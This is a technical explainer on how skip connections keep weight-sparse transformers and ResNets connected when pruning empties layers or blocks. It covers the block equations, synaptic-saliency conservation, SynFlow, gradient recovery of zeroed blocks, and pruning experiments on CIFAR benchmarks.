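# Residual connections and bypassed layers in weight-sparse transformers

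## Transformer blocks, skip connections and weight sparsity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block is either an attention unit, which moves information between tokens, or a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A skip connection, or residual connection, carries each block's input past the block unchanged, and the model adds the block's output to that input.

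That addition decides what happens when a block loses its weights. Consider first a plain network without skip connections, in which each layer computes

h' = φ(W·h + b)

from the previous layer's output h. Here W is a matrix of weights, b a vector of biases (constants that the layer adds whatever its input) and φ a fixed nonlinear function. Set every entry of W to zero and the layer returns φ(b) for every input. No later layer can recover what the input was, so the network gives the same answer to everything, and the failure is obvious. In a transformer, the vectors still reach the next block by the skip connection. The model keeps running and its output still depends on the prompt, so someone who looks only at the output may not notice that a block has stopped working.

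Research on pruning, the practice of removing weights from a network by setting them to zero, distinguishes networks with skip connections from those without. In *Progressive Skeletonization*, de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020) compare two families of image-recognition networks. ResNets have skip connections and still pass a signal when one of their layers has no weights left, while VGG networks have none and need some weights in every layer. According to *Concurrent Training and Layer Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), removing whole layers requires a bypass path around them, which has to be added first to a network like VGG.

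### The block equations

In most current transformers, one block updates a token's vector h as follows:

h' = h + B(N(h))

B is the attention or MLP computation, and N is a normalisation that brings the vector to a standard size before B acts on it. A transformer layer is an attention block followed by an MLP block, so it applies the update twice. Usage varies, and Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, write out the same two steps but call the pair a block.

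The normalisation that matters most for sparse models is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich proposed in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It divides each of the d entries of the vector by their root mean square:

N(h)_i = g_i·h_i / √((h_1² + … + h_d²)/d)

where g_i is a learned scaling factor. The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first. Under RMSNorm an entry of zero therefore stays zero, while LayerNorm would usually shift it to some other value. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, chose RMSNorm so that zero would keep a special meaning. It also let them multiply the factors g_i into the weights of the block without changing how many of those weights are zero.

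The position of the normalisation also matters. The original transformer applied it after the addition, as N(h + B(h)), which is called post-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) analysed the alternative of normalising the block's input. This is the pre-norm form given above, which Kan and colleagues describe as the standard. A newer variant also normalises the block's output, giving h + N(B(N(h))). Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, found it in the open models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. In both later forms, h passes along the skip path unchanged. Under post-norm, even a block that adds nothing outputs N(h) rather than h.

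For an MLP block, the computation B is

B(N(h)) = W_out·GELU(W_in·N(h) + b_in) + b_out

Each row of W_in belongs to one neuron. The neuron multiplies the entries of N(h) by the weights in its row, sums the products, adds its bias from b_in and applies GELU. GELU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs, exactly zero at zero, and close to the input for large positive ones. The matching column of W_out determines what the neuron contributes to each entry of the output.

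An attention block runs several heads in parallel and adds their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps for one head without normalisation. With normalisation included, the head first computes a value vector for each token j, v_j = W_V·N(h_j). It then mixes these vectors for each receiving token i, r_i = Σ_j A_ij·v_j, and adds W_O·r_i to that token's vector. A_ij is how much token i draws on token j. The head calculates it by taking the dot product of a query W_Q·N(h_i) and a key W_K·N(h_j) as a score, dividing by a constant, and applying the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. Each head thus has four weight matrices, of which W_Q and W_K determine where information comes from, while W_V and W_O carry it.

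### The residual stream

Because each block only adds its output to a token's vector, the vector at any depth is the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model looks up for it at the start) and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. It does no computation of its own. Each block takes its input from the stream, and after the last block a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream into scores for the next token.

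A residual channel is one coordinate of the residual stream. A block reads a channel if any of its input weights for that channel is nonzero, and writes to the channel if any of its output weights for it is nonzero. In an MLP block, the input weights are the entries of W_in and the output weights are the entries of W_out. In an attention block, the input weights are the entries of W_Q, W_K and W_V, and the output weights are the entries of W_O.

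For example, suppose that a stream has three channels and a token arrives with h = (5, 1, 7). The root mean square is 5, so with all scaling factors at one, N(h) = (1, 0.2, 1.4). Let the block be an MLP with a single neuron and no biases, whose input weights are (2, 0, 0) and whose output weights are (0, 0, 1). The neuron reads channel 1 and gets 2 × 1 = 2. GELU turns this into about 1.95, which the neuron adds to channel 3, giving h' = (5, 1, 8.95). Channel 1 keeps its value because reading a channel does not change it. The block neither reads nor writes channel 2, though channel 2 slightly rescales the neuron's input through the root mean square, which depends on all three channels. If the output weights were all zero, the block would leave h unchanged.

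In an ordinary dense model, where nearly all weights are nonzero, there is little reason to study single channels of the residual stream, because its coordinates are arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Sparse weights remove most of this freedom, since a rotation would mix the channels and replace zeros with nonzero weights. It therefore makes sense to ask what a single channel, such as channel 1, does in a sparse model.

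### Weight sparsity and how to impose it

Weight sparsity is the fraction of a model's weights that are exactly zero, and density is the remaining fraction. The number of nonzero weights is called L0, after the "L0 norm" that counts the nonzero entries of a vector. The toy block above has six weights, two of them nonzero, so its L0 is 2, its density is one third and its sparsity is two thirds. Pruning papers often give a compression ratio, which is the original number of weights divided by the number that remain. A ratio of 1,000 corresponds to a density of 0.1% and a sparsity of 99.9%.

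Papers do not always calculate sparsity percentages over the same parameters. de Jorge and colleagues count only the weights of convolutional and fully connected layers, leaving out biases and normalisation parameters, while Gao and colleagues also impose sparsity on biases and token embeddings. Weight sparsity is also distinct from activation sparsity, since a neuron whose weights are all nonzero may still be inactive on most inputs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for any given token, but their weights are still dense because almost none of them are zero.

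The simplest way to make a model sparse is magnitude masking, which keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. Researchers can apply it once to a trained model, in rounds with more training in between, or after every training step, as Gao and colleagues do.

Pruning also requires choosing which weights to compare with each other. *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning* (2020) describes the two basic options. A global rule applies one threshold to the whole network, so the density of each matrix depends on how many of its weights exceed that threshold. A uniform rule prunes every matrix to the same density. For example, one matrix might have weights with absolute values 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. If half of the eight weights are kept, the global rule keeps all of the first matrix and none of the second, while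 the uniform rule keeps two weights in each.

A fixed budget for each matrix prevents this failure, but it is not a complete safeguard. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) notes that a fixed fraction of a very small layer is very few weights, so keeping the same fraction in every layer brings the smallest layer close to empty first.

Pruning can accidentally cause layer collapse, which *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) defines as the removal of every weight in a single weight layer while removable weights remain elsewhere in the network. Liao, Quétu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer Collapse Can be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*, use the term differently, for a layer in which each neuron is either always on or always off. Such a layer is linear and can be merged into the next one, and they try to cause this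 kind of collapse deliberately.

In Tanaka and colleagues' sense, a "weight layer" is one weight matrix, and a transformer block has several. It follows that layer collapse inside a transformer can mean quite different things:

- If W_out is empty, the MLP block adds only its bias b_out.
- If W_in is empty, the neurons still produce outputs, but these depend on the biases alone.
- If W_V or W_O is empty in every head, the attention block carries nothing from token to token.
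- If only W_Q is empty, and the head has no biases, all its scores are zero and the softmax gives every available token an equal share. The head then adds an average of their values, which still depends on the input.

Conversely, a block can have nonzero weights in every matrix and still add nothing to the residual stream, for instance if W_in feeds only neurons whose columns in W_out are empty. Counting the remaining weights in each matrix is therefore not enough to tell whether a block has any effect.

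### Circuits, ablation and bypass

Most pruning research aims for smaller models that need less compute. Researchers who train weight-sparse transformers want models that are easier to understand, and accept that these take far more compute to train and run than dense models of equal ability. They work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what algorithms a trained network carries out. This is hard in dense models because each neuron connects to every channel, and a single concept is typically spread over many neurons that also take part in other concepts, which the field calls superposition. When each neuron has only a few connections, training has less room to spread a concept out, and a person can follow the connections that exist. Researchers hope to read a computation from the weights, as one can in the toy block, where a neuron takes input from channel 1 with weight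 2 and writes to channel 3 with weight 1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) observe in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that the zero weights need no explanation because they contribute nothing to the model's behaviour.

Such a reading produces a circuit, which is a small set of neurons and channels, with the weights joining them, said to carry out one task. Gao and colleagues treat the circuit as a graph whose nodes are individual neurons, attention channels (single coordinates of a query, key or value), and the reads and writes of single residual channels. The edges are the nonzero weights between these nodes. The toy block is the smallest possible MLP circuit under this definition, with three nodes (one read, one neuron, one write) and two edges.

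To test whether a component matters, researchers ablate it, which means replacing its output and seeing what changes. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with its average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input. For a whole block, zero ablation gives h' = h, as if the block were absent, while mean ablation makes the model add the same vector on every input. Two common measures of the effect are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the change in cross-entropy, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use both when they set single weights to zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities are from the original ones. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

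In a structural bypass of a transformer block, no path of nonzero weights carries input-dependent information through the block to the model's output. In a functional bypass, such paths exist, but removing the block changes the model's predictions by less than a stated tolerance. A constant block adds the same vector whatever its input, because only its biases affect its output.

The weights alone show whether a block is structurally bypassed, but checking whether it is safe to delete requires running the model, and the answer may depend on the text used and the change in output tolerated. A block with constant output is structurally bypassed because it passes on no information about its input, but it is not necessarily safe to delete. If the toy neuron has input weights of zero and a bias of 1, it adds GELU(1), about 0.84, to channel 3 for every token. Later blocks may have been trained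 with that 0.84 present, so removing it can change their outputs.

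## Why emptying a block leaves the network connected

What a block still adds after losing some of its weights follows directly from the block equations:

| What is zero | What the block or head still adds | Does this depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|
| W_out and b_out | nothing | no |
| W_in | W_out·GELU(b_in) + b_out | no |
| for each neuron, its input weights or its output weights | W_out·GELU(b_in) + b_out | no |
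| W_V or W_O of a head without biases | nothing | no |
| W_Q or W_K of a head without biases | W_O times the plain average of the values | yes |

In the first case the MLP block is an exact identity. Khemais (2026), in *Exact Network Surgery*, proves the same for a whole transformer layer. If W_O and W_out are zero and neither has a bias, the layer returns its input unchanged, whatever its other weights are. The one real exception is that zero times an infinite activation is undefined in computer arithmetic. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) uses this identity to enlarge the open model LLaMA2-7B from 32 layers to 40 by inserting copies of existing layers with those two matrices set to zero. The enlarged model starts with the same outputs as the original, and further training on code and mathematics changes only the new layers.

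The next two rows describe constant blocks. An example for the third row is an MLP block with two neurons. One neuron reads channel 1 with weight 2 but has no output weights, and the other writes to channel 3 with weight 1 but has no input weights. Both matrices contain a nonzero weight, but the block's output doesn't depend on its input, so anything the block adds comes only from its biases.

One can remove a constant block without changing the model's output by adding the vector it outputs to the output bias of the previous block. No other block reads the residual stream between the two, so every later block receives the same input as before.

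### Attention heads

A head adds nothing if its value matrix W_V or its output matrix W_O is empty. It also adds nothing if W_V writes only to value channels that W_O does not read, the same mismatch as in the neurons above.

A head with an empty query or key matrix, by contrast, still passes on the plain average of its values. For the i-th token, which can draw on itself and the i − 1 tokens before it, the head adds

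(1/i)·Σ_j W_O·W_V·N(h_j)

This average can be useful. Gao and colleagues describe a head, number 125 in one of their models, whose queries are close to zero and whose keys are constant. It averages a value that is high at opening brackets and writes the result to residual channel 1249, which then indicates how deeply a list is nested. A later head uses that channel to determine whether to close one bracket or two. The average shrinks as the text grows, so they predicted that the model would get the nesting wrong in very long lists, and the full, unpruned model did. A test that treated heads without queries as inactive would have missed an essential part of this circuit.

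Some of these models also have an attention sink, which is a learned number s for each head that enters the denominator of the softmax:

A_ij = exp(score_ij) / (e^s + Σ_k exp(score_ik))

The shares now sum to less than one. In a head with an empty query matrix, each of i tokens gets a share of 1/(i + e^s). With ten tokens, the head adds half the average of the values when e^s = 10, and a hundredth when e^s = 990. A strong sink can therefore reduce a head's output almost to zero while the head stays structurally connected, so the bypass is at most functional. In the later head of the bracket circuit, a strong sink acts as a useful threshold, and the head writes only when the nesting depth makes its query large enough.

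A sink also lets some information about the input through a head whose value matrix W_V is zero, if the values have a bias b_V. Without a sink, the attention shares sum to one, so the head adds the constant W_O·b_V. With a sink, the head adds this vector multiplied by the sum of the shares, which depends on the queries and keys.

Skip connections connect each token only to its own earlier state. If one attention block is empty, the others can still move information between tokens, but if all of them are empty, the prediction can depend only on the current token. For this reason, *Drive vs. Decay* (2026), which considers starting the MLP blocks of a predictive model at zero, leaves the attention output matrices at their usual starting values. Setting those to zero as well would prevent information in the context tokens from reaching the tokens to be predicted.

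### Counting paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explain the effect of skip connections by counting paths. Leaving out the normalisation, two blocks compute

h_2 = h_0 + B_1(h_0) + B_2(h_0 + B_1(h_0))

A path can go through each block or around it along the residual connection, so n blocks give 2^n paths from input to output. Emptying one block removes only the half that go through it. A network without residual connections has a single path, so emptying any layer disconnects the input from the output.

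Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers, which means 16 blocks and 65,536 paths. Emptying one block leaves 32,768 paths. Even with all 16 blocks empty, one path still runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding.

Veit and colleagues tested this view on a trained image-recognition ResNet with 54 blocks. Deleting any one block barely changed the error, except for the few blocks that reduce image resolution, whose removal had a modest effect. Deleting any layer of a VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the ResNet left 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number, and the error was around 20%.

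Path counting shows that a network is still connected, but it is a poor guide to how much a block matters. Because blocks are nonlinear, B_2(h_0 + B_1(h_0)) is not the sum of B_2(h_0) and B_2(B_1(h_0)), so the paths are not separate contributions that can be added up. The paths also differ in importance. Veit and colleagues found that more than 95% of the paths in their network run through 19 to 35 blocks. However, the gradient a path carries in training falls roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on it, and paths through more than about 20 blocks contributed almost nothing.

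### Conservation of synaptic saliency

A more quantitative account starts from a score for each weight. Tanaka and colleagues define the synaptic saliency of a weight θ as

S(θ) = θ·∂R/∂θ

where R is any single number calculated from the network's output, such as the training loss. The score estimates how strongly R depends on the weight. They prove two conservation laws for feedforward networks whose activation function satisfies φ(z) = φ'(z)·z. Linear functions satisfy this condition, and so does ReLU, which keeps positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero.

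Under the neuron-wise law, the scores of the weights into a hidden neuron, including its bias, have the same sum as the scores of the weights out of it. If z is the neuron's total input, the outgoing scores sum to φ(z)·∂R/∂φ(z) and the incoming scores sum to z·∂R/∂z. By the chain rule, the incoming sum equals z·φ'(z)·∂R/∂φ(z), and the condition on φ makes the two sums equal.

The network-wise law applies to any cut, which is a set of weights whose removal disconnects the input from the output, with every weight in the set necessary for this. The scores in every cut have the same sum, which equals the sum of y_i·∂R/∂y_i over the outputs y_i. Biases count as weights from an extra input that is always 1.

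In a plain network, each layer's weights form a cut (together with the biases of later layers, if there are any). A layer with 100 weights has the same total score as one with 10,000, so the average weight in the larger layer scores a hundredth as much. A method that scores the weights once and applies a single threshold will empty the largest layer first. Tanaka and colleagues observed this inverse relation between layer size and average score in VGG-19 for SNIP and GraSP, two existing pruning methods with closely related scores.

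### A residual block is not a cut

The weights of a residual block do not separate the network's input from its output, because the skip connection goes around them. Tanaka and colleagues write that their conservation laws apply to residual layers, which is correct if each skip connection is treated as an edge with a fixed weight of 1 and included in the cut. But no pruning method can remove an identity skip edge, and the block's share of the total score is not fixed.

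Two networks with one number per layer show the difference. Let R be the output y itself. In the plain network

y = w_2·w_1·x

the score of w_1 is w_1·w_2·x, which is y, and the score of w_2 is also y. Each weight is a cut by itself. With w_1 = 0.01, w_2 = 0.5 and x = 1, the output is 0.005, and both weights score 0.005 although one is fifty times larger than the other. In the residual network

y = (1 + w_2)·(1 + w_1)·x

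the same numbers give an output of 1.515. The weight of block 1 scores w_1·(1 + w_2)·x = 0.015, and the skip edge around it scores (1 + w_2)·x = 1.5. Only together do they add up to the output. As w_1 goes to zero, the networks behave as follows:

| w_1 | Plain network: output and score of each weight | Residual network: output | Score of block 1 | Score of its skip edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1.515 | 0.015 | 1.5 |
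| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.5015 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Removing block 1 from the plain network reduces the output and both scores to zero. In the residual network, it reduces block 1's score to zero but lowers the output by only about 1%. Because this example is linear, the output is the sum of its four paths, 1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.005 = 1.515. Removing block 1 removes the two paths that pass through it, which together contribute 0.015.

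The neuron-wise law still applies inside a residual block. With ReLU neurons, W_in and b_in together have the same total score as W_out. The law therefore relates the total scores of the two matrices in a block to each other, but not to those of matrices in other blocks.

A similar pattern appears in how weights change during training. Tanaka and colleagues show that in a plain network trained with very small steps, the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer, which makes it hard for one layer to shrink alone. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) study conserved quantities, which stay constant during training, in networks with skip connections. For each ReLU neuron, the sum of its squared output weights minus the sum of its squared input weights is conserved. Adding a skip connection does not alter this, because it does not change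 how the output depends on the weights. But they prove that in residual networks with ReLU blocks, no conserved quantity links just the output weights of one block to the input weights of the next. These results are for plain gradient descent. Most language models use optimisers from the Adam family, and for a simplified version of Adam they found almost no conserved quantities.

These laws therefore allow a single residual block to shrink to zero. In at least one simple task, training drives blocks there without any pruning. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) train the two-block residual network from the scalar example to reproduce its input, with noise added to the correct answers. Any weights with (1 + w_2)·(1 + w_1) = 1 do this equally well, but stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps based on a few examples at a time, drifts to the solutions where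 the noisy gradients are smallest on average. These are w_1 = w_2 = 0 and w_1 = w_2 = −2.

When the weights were full matrices instead of single numbers, they did not generally reach zero in training, even with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights. But when Arditi and colleagues wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, the weights collapsed to zero without weight decay. Transformer blocks also contain such products, W_out after W_in and W_O after W_V. However, the blocks in this task have nothing useful to do, so the result is evidence only about blocks that the model does not need.

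### Where transformers break the laws

Transformers violate the assumptions behind the saliency laws in three places:

- GELU does not satisfy φ(z) = φ'(z)·z. At z = 1 its value is about 0.84, while its slope times z is about 1.08, so the incoming scores of such a neuron sum to 29% more than the outgoing ones.
- In attention, the input affects both the values and the shares with which the softmax mixes them. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, examine the corresponding score for activations, gradient times input. They show that conservation fails by an amount that depends on how the attention scores vary with the inputs.
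- RMSNorm gives the same result when its whole input is doubled. The sum of h_i times the gradient that reaches h_i through the normalisation is therefore zero, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. Ali and colleagues prove the equivalent result for LayerNorm.

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the attention shares and the normalisation factor as constants when they calculate the gradient. One can do the same for GELU by fixing the ratio GELU(z)/z. The model is then linear for a given input, with biases as extra inputs, and both laws hold exactly.

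Only this linearised version carries over to transformers, and it describes one input at a time. It also gives every weight in W_Q and W_K a score of zero, because those matrices act only through the attention shares. A pruning method that used these scores would remove all the query and key weights first, even in heads that depend on them.

### What SynFlow's guarantee covers

Tanaka and colleagues designed a pruning method, SynFlow, to avoid layer collapse. It replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in a vector of ones and sums the outputs to get R. This needs no data and gives no weight a negative score. R is a path norm, which multiplies the weights along each path and sums the products over all paths. It is also useful for finding disconnected blocks. SynFlow removes the lowest-scoring weights in 100 rounds and recalculates the scores each time, so the remaining weights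 in a layer score higher as the layer shrinks.

One pruning theorem applies to any method whose scores are positive and conserved. If the weights removed in each round have a smaller total score than an entire layer whenever possible, the method never causes an avoidable layer collapse. The proof is that disconnecting the network in one round would require removing a complete cut, and every cut has the same total score as an entire layer, which is more than the method removes in a round.

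This does not protect a residual block. In the scalar example all weights are positive, so SynFlow's scores are the ones calculated above. In the plain network each weight has the full score of 0.005, so no permitted round can remove either. In the residual network a round may remove any weights that score less than 1.515 in total, so it can remove block 1, which scores 0.015. The theorem guarantees that the input stays connected to the output, which the identity skip connections already ensure.

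The guarantee therefore matters only for weights that every path through a transformer must use, such as the embedding and the unembedding. But Gao and colleagues' models also have a separate dense table that adds a score for each possible next token based on the current token alone, so the output would still depend on the last token of the prompt even if every other weight were zero.

Some skip connections in ResNets contain a trainable convolution that adjusts the size of the signal, and a pruning method can remove this convolution. *Dense for the Price of Sparse* (2021) reports that in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, SynFlow removed these convolutions completely and left roughly equal numbers of weights in the other layers. The theorem allows SynFlow to empty either the skip connection, as here, or the block, because the other route still connects the input to the output.

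### When an emptied block can recover

Skip connections also carry gradients backwards past an empty layer, as de Jorge and colleagues note, so the blocks before it can go on learning. Whether the empty block itself can recover depends on which of its weights are zero. For an MLP block, let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output, z = W_in·N(h) + b_in the inputs to its neurons, and a = GELU(z) their activations. For one token, the gradients are

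∂L/∂W_out = g·aᵀ

∂L/∂W_in = ((W_outᵀ·g) ⊙ GELU'(z))·N(h)ᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The gradient for W_out requires active neurons, and the gradient for W_in requires nonzero output weights.

If only W_out is zero, the neurons are still active and W_out gets a gradient. W_in gets none at first, but starts to learn once W_out has changed, normally at the second step. *LLaMA Pro* trains its added layers from this state. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the activations must also not be orthogonal to the gradient signal over the training data, or the contributions of different examples would cancel out.

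If only W_in is zero, it gets a gradient through W_out, because the slope of GELU at zero is 0.5. The slope of ReLU at zero is 0 by the usual convention, so with ReLU the neurons would also need positive biases.

If W_in, W_out and the biases are all zero, then a = 0 and W_outᵀ·g = 0, so b_out is the only parameter that gets a gradient. The block can learn to add a constant vector, but W_in and W_out stay at zero permanently because b_out does not appear in either formula. A nonzero b_in would be enough to prevent this, because it keeps some neurons active and so gives W_out a gradient.

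By the same reasoning, a single neuron can recover if it has lost only its input weights or only its output weights, but not if it has lost both along with its bias. Sparse biases, such as those in Gao and colleagues' models, are therefore riskier than they may seem. Marcotte and colleagues' result adds to the concern, because a ReLU neuron that starts with balanced input and output weights can lose them only together under plain gradient descent.

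Attention heads have two such pairs of matrices. In a head without biases, if W_V and W_O are both zero, none of the four matrices gets a gradient. If W_Q and W_K are both zero, neither of them gets a gradient, and the head can only keep averaging its values.

The MLP blocks of LLaMA models are more fragile than GELU blocks because they multiply two functions of the input, each with its own input matrix. If both input matrices are zero, each blocks the other's gradient and the output matrix gets none either, so the block cannot recover even if all its output weights are intact. *LLaMA Pro* reports a related problem when the normalisation's scaling factors are set to zero, because they then get no gradient from the MLP.

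For blocks of the form h + α·B(h), where α is a learned number, Khemais proves that gradient descent cannot leave the state in which both α and the output matrix of B are zero. A 600-step training run from that state confirmed this, with gradients of exactly zero throughout. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) finds the same in an add-on module for the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and notes that weight decay does not help, since it leaves a zero at zero. The module's benchmark results still improved while one branch was inactive, because a second route kept learning.

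These conditions determine only whether a gradient exists. A removed weight can become nonzero again only if the pruning method allows it. Methods that fix the set of removed weights in advance hold them at zero whatever their gradients. Gao and colleagues calculate gradients for all weights, including those that are currently zero, but the next round of masking sets a growing weight back to zero unless it has become one of the largest in its matrix.

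## Pruning experiments on networks with and without skip connections

Most experimental evidence on empty layers comes from image recognition. The networks in these studies consist mainly of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. A common test is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, on which random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

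### Layer collapse in VGG networks

Tanaka and colleagues pruned networks before training them. As they removed more weights from a VGG-16 network, its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a test with 100 classes, dropped suddenly at a point that depended on the pruning method. They attribute the drop to layer collapse.

To compare methods, "Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow" defines the maximum compression of a network with N weights in L layers as N/L, which leaves one weight per layer. The version of VGG-16 for small images has about 14.7 million weights in 14 layers, so it can be compressed by a factor of about a million before any layer has to be empty. A chain of 14 weights can learn very little, so N/L is a limit on connectivity and not a practical target. Of the five methods the paper tests, only its own, SynFlow, reached this limit.

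The other four methods emptied different layers first when applied to VGG-19:

- Random pruning removes the same fraction of every layer, so the smallest layer runs out first. In VGG-16, the first layer has 1,728 weights and the largest layers have 2.4 million each. At a compression ratio of 10,000, random pruning leaves an average of 0.17 weights in the first layer and 236 in each of the largest.
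- Magnitude pruning before training empties the widest layers first, because standard initialisation gives the weights in wide layers smaller random values.
- SNIP and GraSP empty the layer with the most weights, as the conservation laws predict.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence for the explanation of magnitude pruning. When every layer's initial weights had the same variance, magnitude pruning removed the same fraction of each layer and did no better than random pruning.

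Magnitude pruning works better in rounds, with training before each round. Tanaka and colleagues found that training a VGG-19 network made the average squared weight in a layer roughly inversely proportional to the layer's size. So as a large layer shrinks, its remaining weights tend to grow relative to those in other layers, which protects them in the next round. The network still collapsed when there were too few rounds.

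### Residual networks at extreme sparsity

de Jorge and colleagues compared VGG-19 with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, again pruning before training. They removed weights in 300 steps and recalculated the scores at each step. One of their methods, Iterative SNIP, removes weights permanently, while the other, FORCE, lets them return in later steps. Gradual pruning took ResNet-50 to 99.99% sparsity without reducing it to chance accuracy, but Iterative SNIP could not take VGG-19 beyond 99.9%.

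At 99.9% sparsity, every pruning method tested had removed all the weights from some layers of ResNet-50, but the skip connections carried signals past those layers. A ResNet block runs two or three convolutions in a row, so a single convolution with no weights left stops signals from passing through the sequence.

The network still learned with these layers empty. FORCE and Iterative SNIP left more layers of ResNet-50 empty than GraSP did, but kept many more weights in a few deep layers. Both methods reached over 80% accuracy at this sparsity, while single-step methods were close to chance. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that a few layers with more weights are more efficient than many extremely sparse ones.

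The sparsity figures overstate how small these networks are. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million prunable weights, so 99.99% sparsity leaves about 2,300. But the network also keeps about 50,000 biases and batch-normalisation parameters. Batch normalisation gives each channel a learned scale and shift, and it still outputs the shift when all the weights in the preceding convolution have been pruned. A bypassed block can therefore still output a constant.

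Skip connections also do not guarantee that a pruned network can learn. At 99% sparsity, single-step SNIP reduced the accuracy of both ResNet-50 and VGG-19 to chance, while random pruning left them with about 75% and 82% accuracy. Calculating SNIP's scores from more images raised its accuracy to almost 90%. On ImageNet, a much larger test with 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 pruned to 95% sparsity reached 57.2% accuracy with random pruning, 44.3% with SNIP and 59.0% with FORCE.

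A later experiment shows how differently accuracy declines in networks with and without skip connections. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) trained each network, removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their values from early in training, and repeated the cycle up to 40 times. The table gives each network's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 over three runs and the approximate number of remaining weights, calculated from layer sizes.

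| Sparsity | VGG-16: weights left | VGG-16: accuracy | ResNet-20: weights left | ResNet-20: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.85% | 170,000 | 93.5% | 3,100 | 77.1% |
| 99.62% | 56,000 | 91.9% | 1,000 | 63.4% |
| 99.88% | 18,000 | 51.5% | 340 | 45.7% |
| 99.96% | 6,000 | 10.0% | 110 | 22.6% |
| 99.99% | not reported | not reported | 36 | 12.9% |

VGG-16 performed at chance in all three runs with about 6,000 weights left, although that was enough for hundreds in every layer. Pruning in rounds therefore did not prevent collapse, even at a compression ratio of about 2,500, far below N/L. ResNet-20's performance declined gradually and was still better than chance with about 110 weights. It came close to chance only at 36 weights, which may be too few to solve the task.

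Vandersmissen and Oramas inspected the weights and found that magnitude pruning had emptied layers in both VGG-16 and the ResNets. In the ResNets, the empty layers were in the skip connections, so the signal still passed through the blocks. Their results therefore do not show that a ResNet can keep working without its blocks.

### Skip connections with weights

Most skip connections in a ResNet are identities, but those around blocks that change the resolution or the number of channels usually contain a small convolution S, which pruning can remove. Leaving out normalisation and activation functions, such a block computes

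h' = S(h) + B(h)

If pruning removes every weight in S, the block becomes an ordinary layer, h' = B(h), which every path through the network must use. If it also removes every weight in B, the network is disconnected. ResNet-20 has two convolutions like S, and ResNet-50 has four.

Whether skip convolutions survive depends on the pruning method. Frankle and colleagues pruned networks before training and measured the sparsity of each layer. They chose the highest overall sparsity at which magnitude pruning after training still matched the accuracy of the full network. For ResNet-50, that sparsity was only 67.2%, yet SynFlow removed every weight from three of the four skip convolutions. SNIP, GraSP and magnitude pruning removed about the same fraction of weights from the skip convolutions as from neighbouring layers, and a much smaller fraction in ResNet-18 and ResNet-20.

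SynFlow removes these convolutions because it scores each weight by the paths that run through it. A signal can take many routes between the neurons of the block's successive layers, while the skip convolution connects each input channel directly to each output channel. The skip convolution's weights are therefore on fewer paths and get lower scores.

The same scoring leads SynFlow to remove whole neurons. Once a neuron loses an output weight, fewer paths run through its input weights, so their scores fall and SynFlow is more likely to remove them in the next round. In ResNet-50, SynFlow removed 29% of the neurons (here, convolutional channels), while magnitude pruning removed almost none. Nearly half of the neurons SynFlow removed were in the empty skip convolutions.

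Vandersmissen and Oramas suspect that losing skip convolutions makes a network harder to train, especially a deep one like ResNet-50. The results of Frankle and colleagues suggest that any such effect is small at moderate sparsity. The ResNet-50 pruned by SynFlow was about as accurate as those pruned by SNIP and by magnitude, even though three of its four skip convolutions were empty. This is only indirect evidence, because the networks also differed in their other layers.

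Transformers normally have only identity skip connections, so de Jorge and colleagues' findings on empty layers are more relevant to them than those on skip convolutions.

### Keeping a weight in every layer

The accuracy of a network pruned before training seems to depend less on which weights a method removes than on how many it removes from each layer. When Frankle and colleagues randomly rearranged the remaining weights within each layer, accuracy stayed the same or improved for every method. The same change reduced accuracy when they pruned by magnitude after training.

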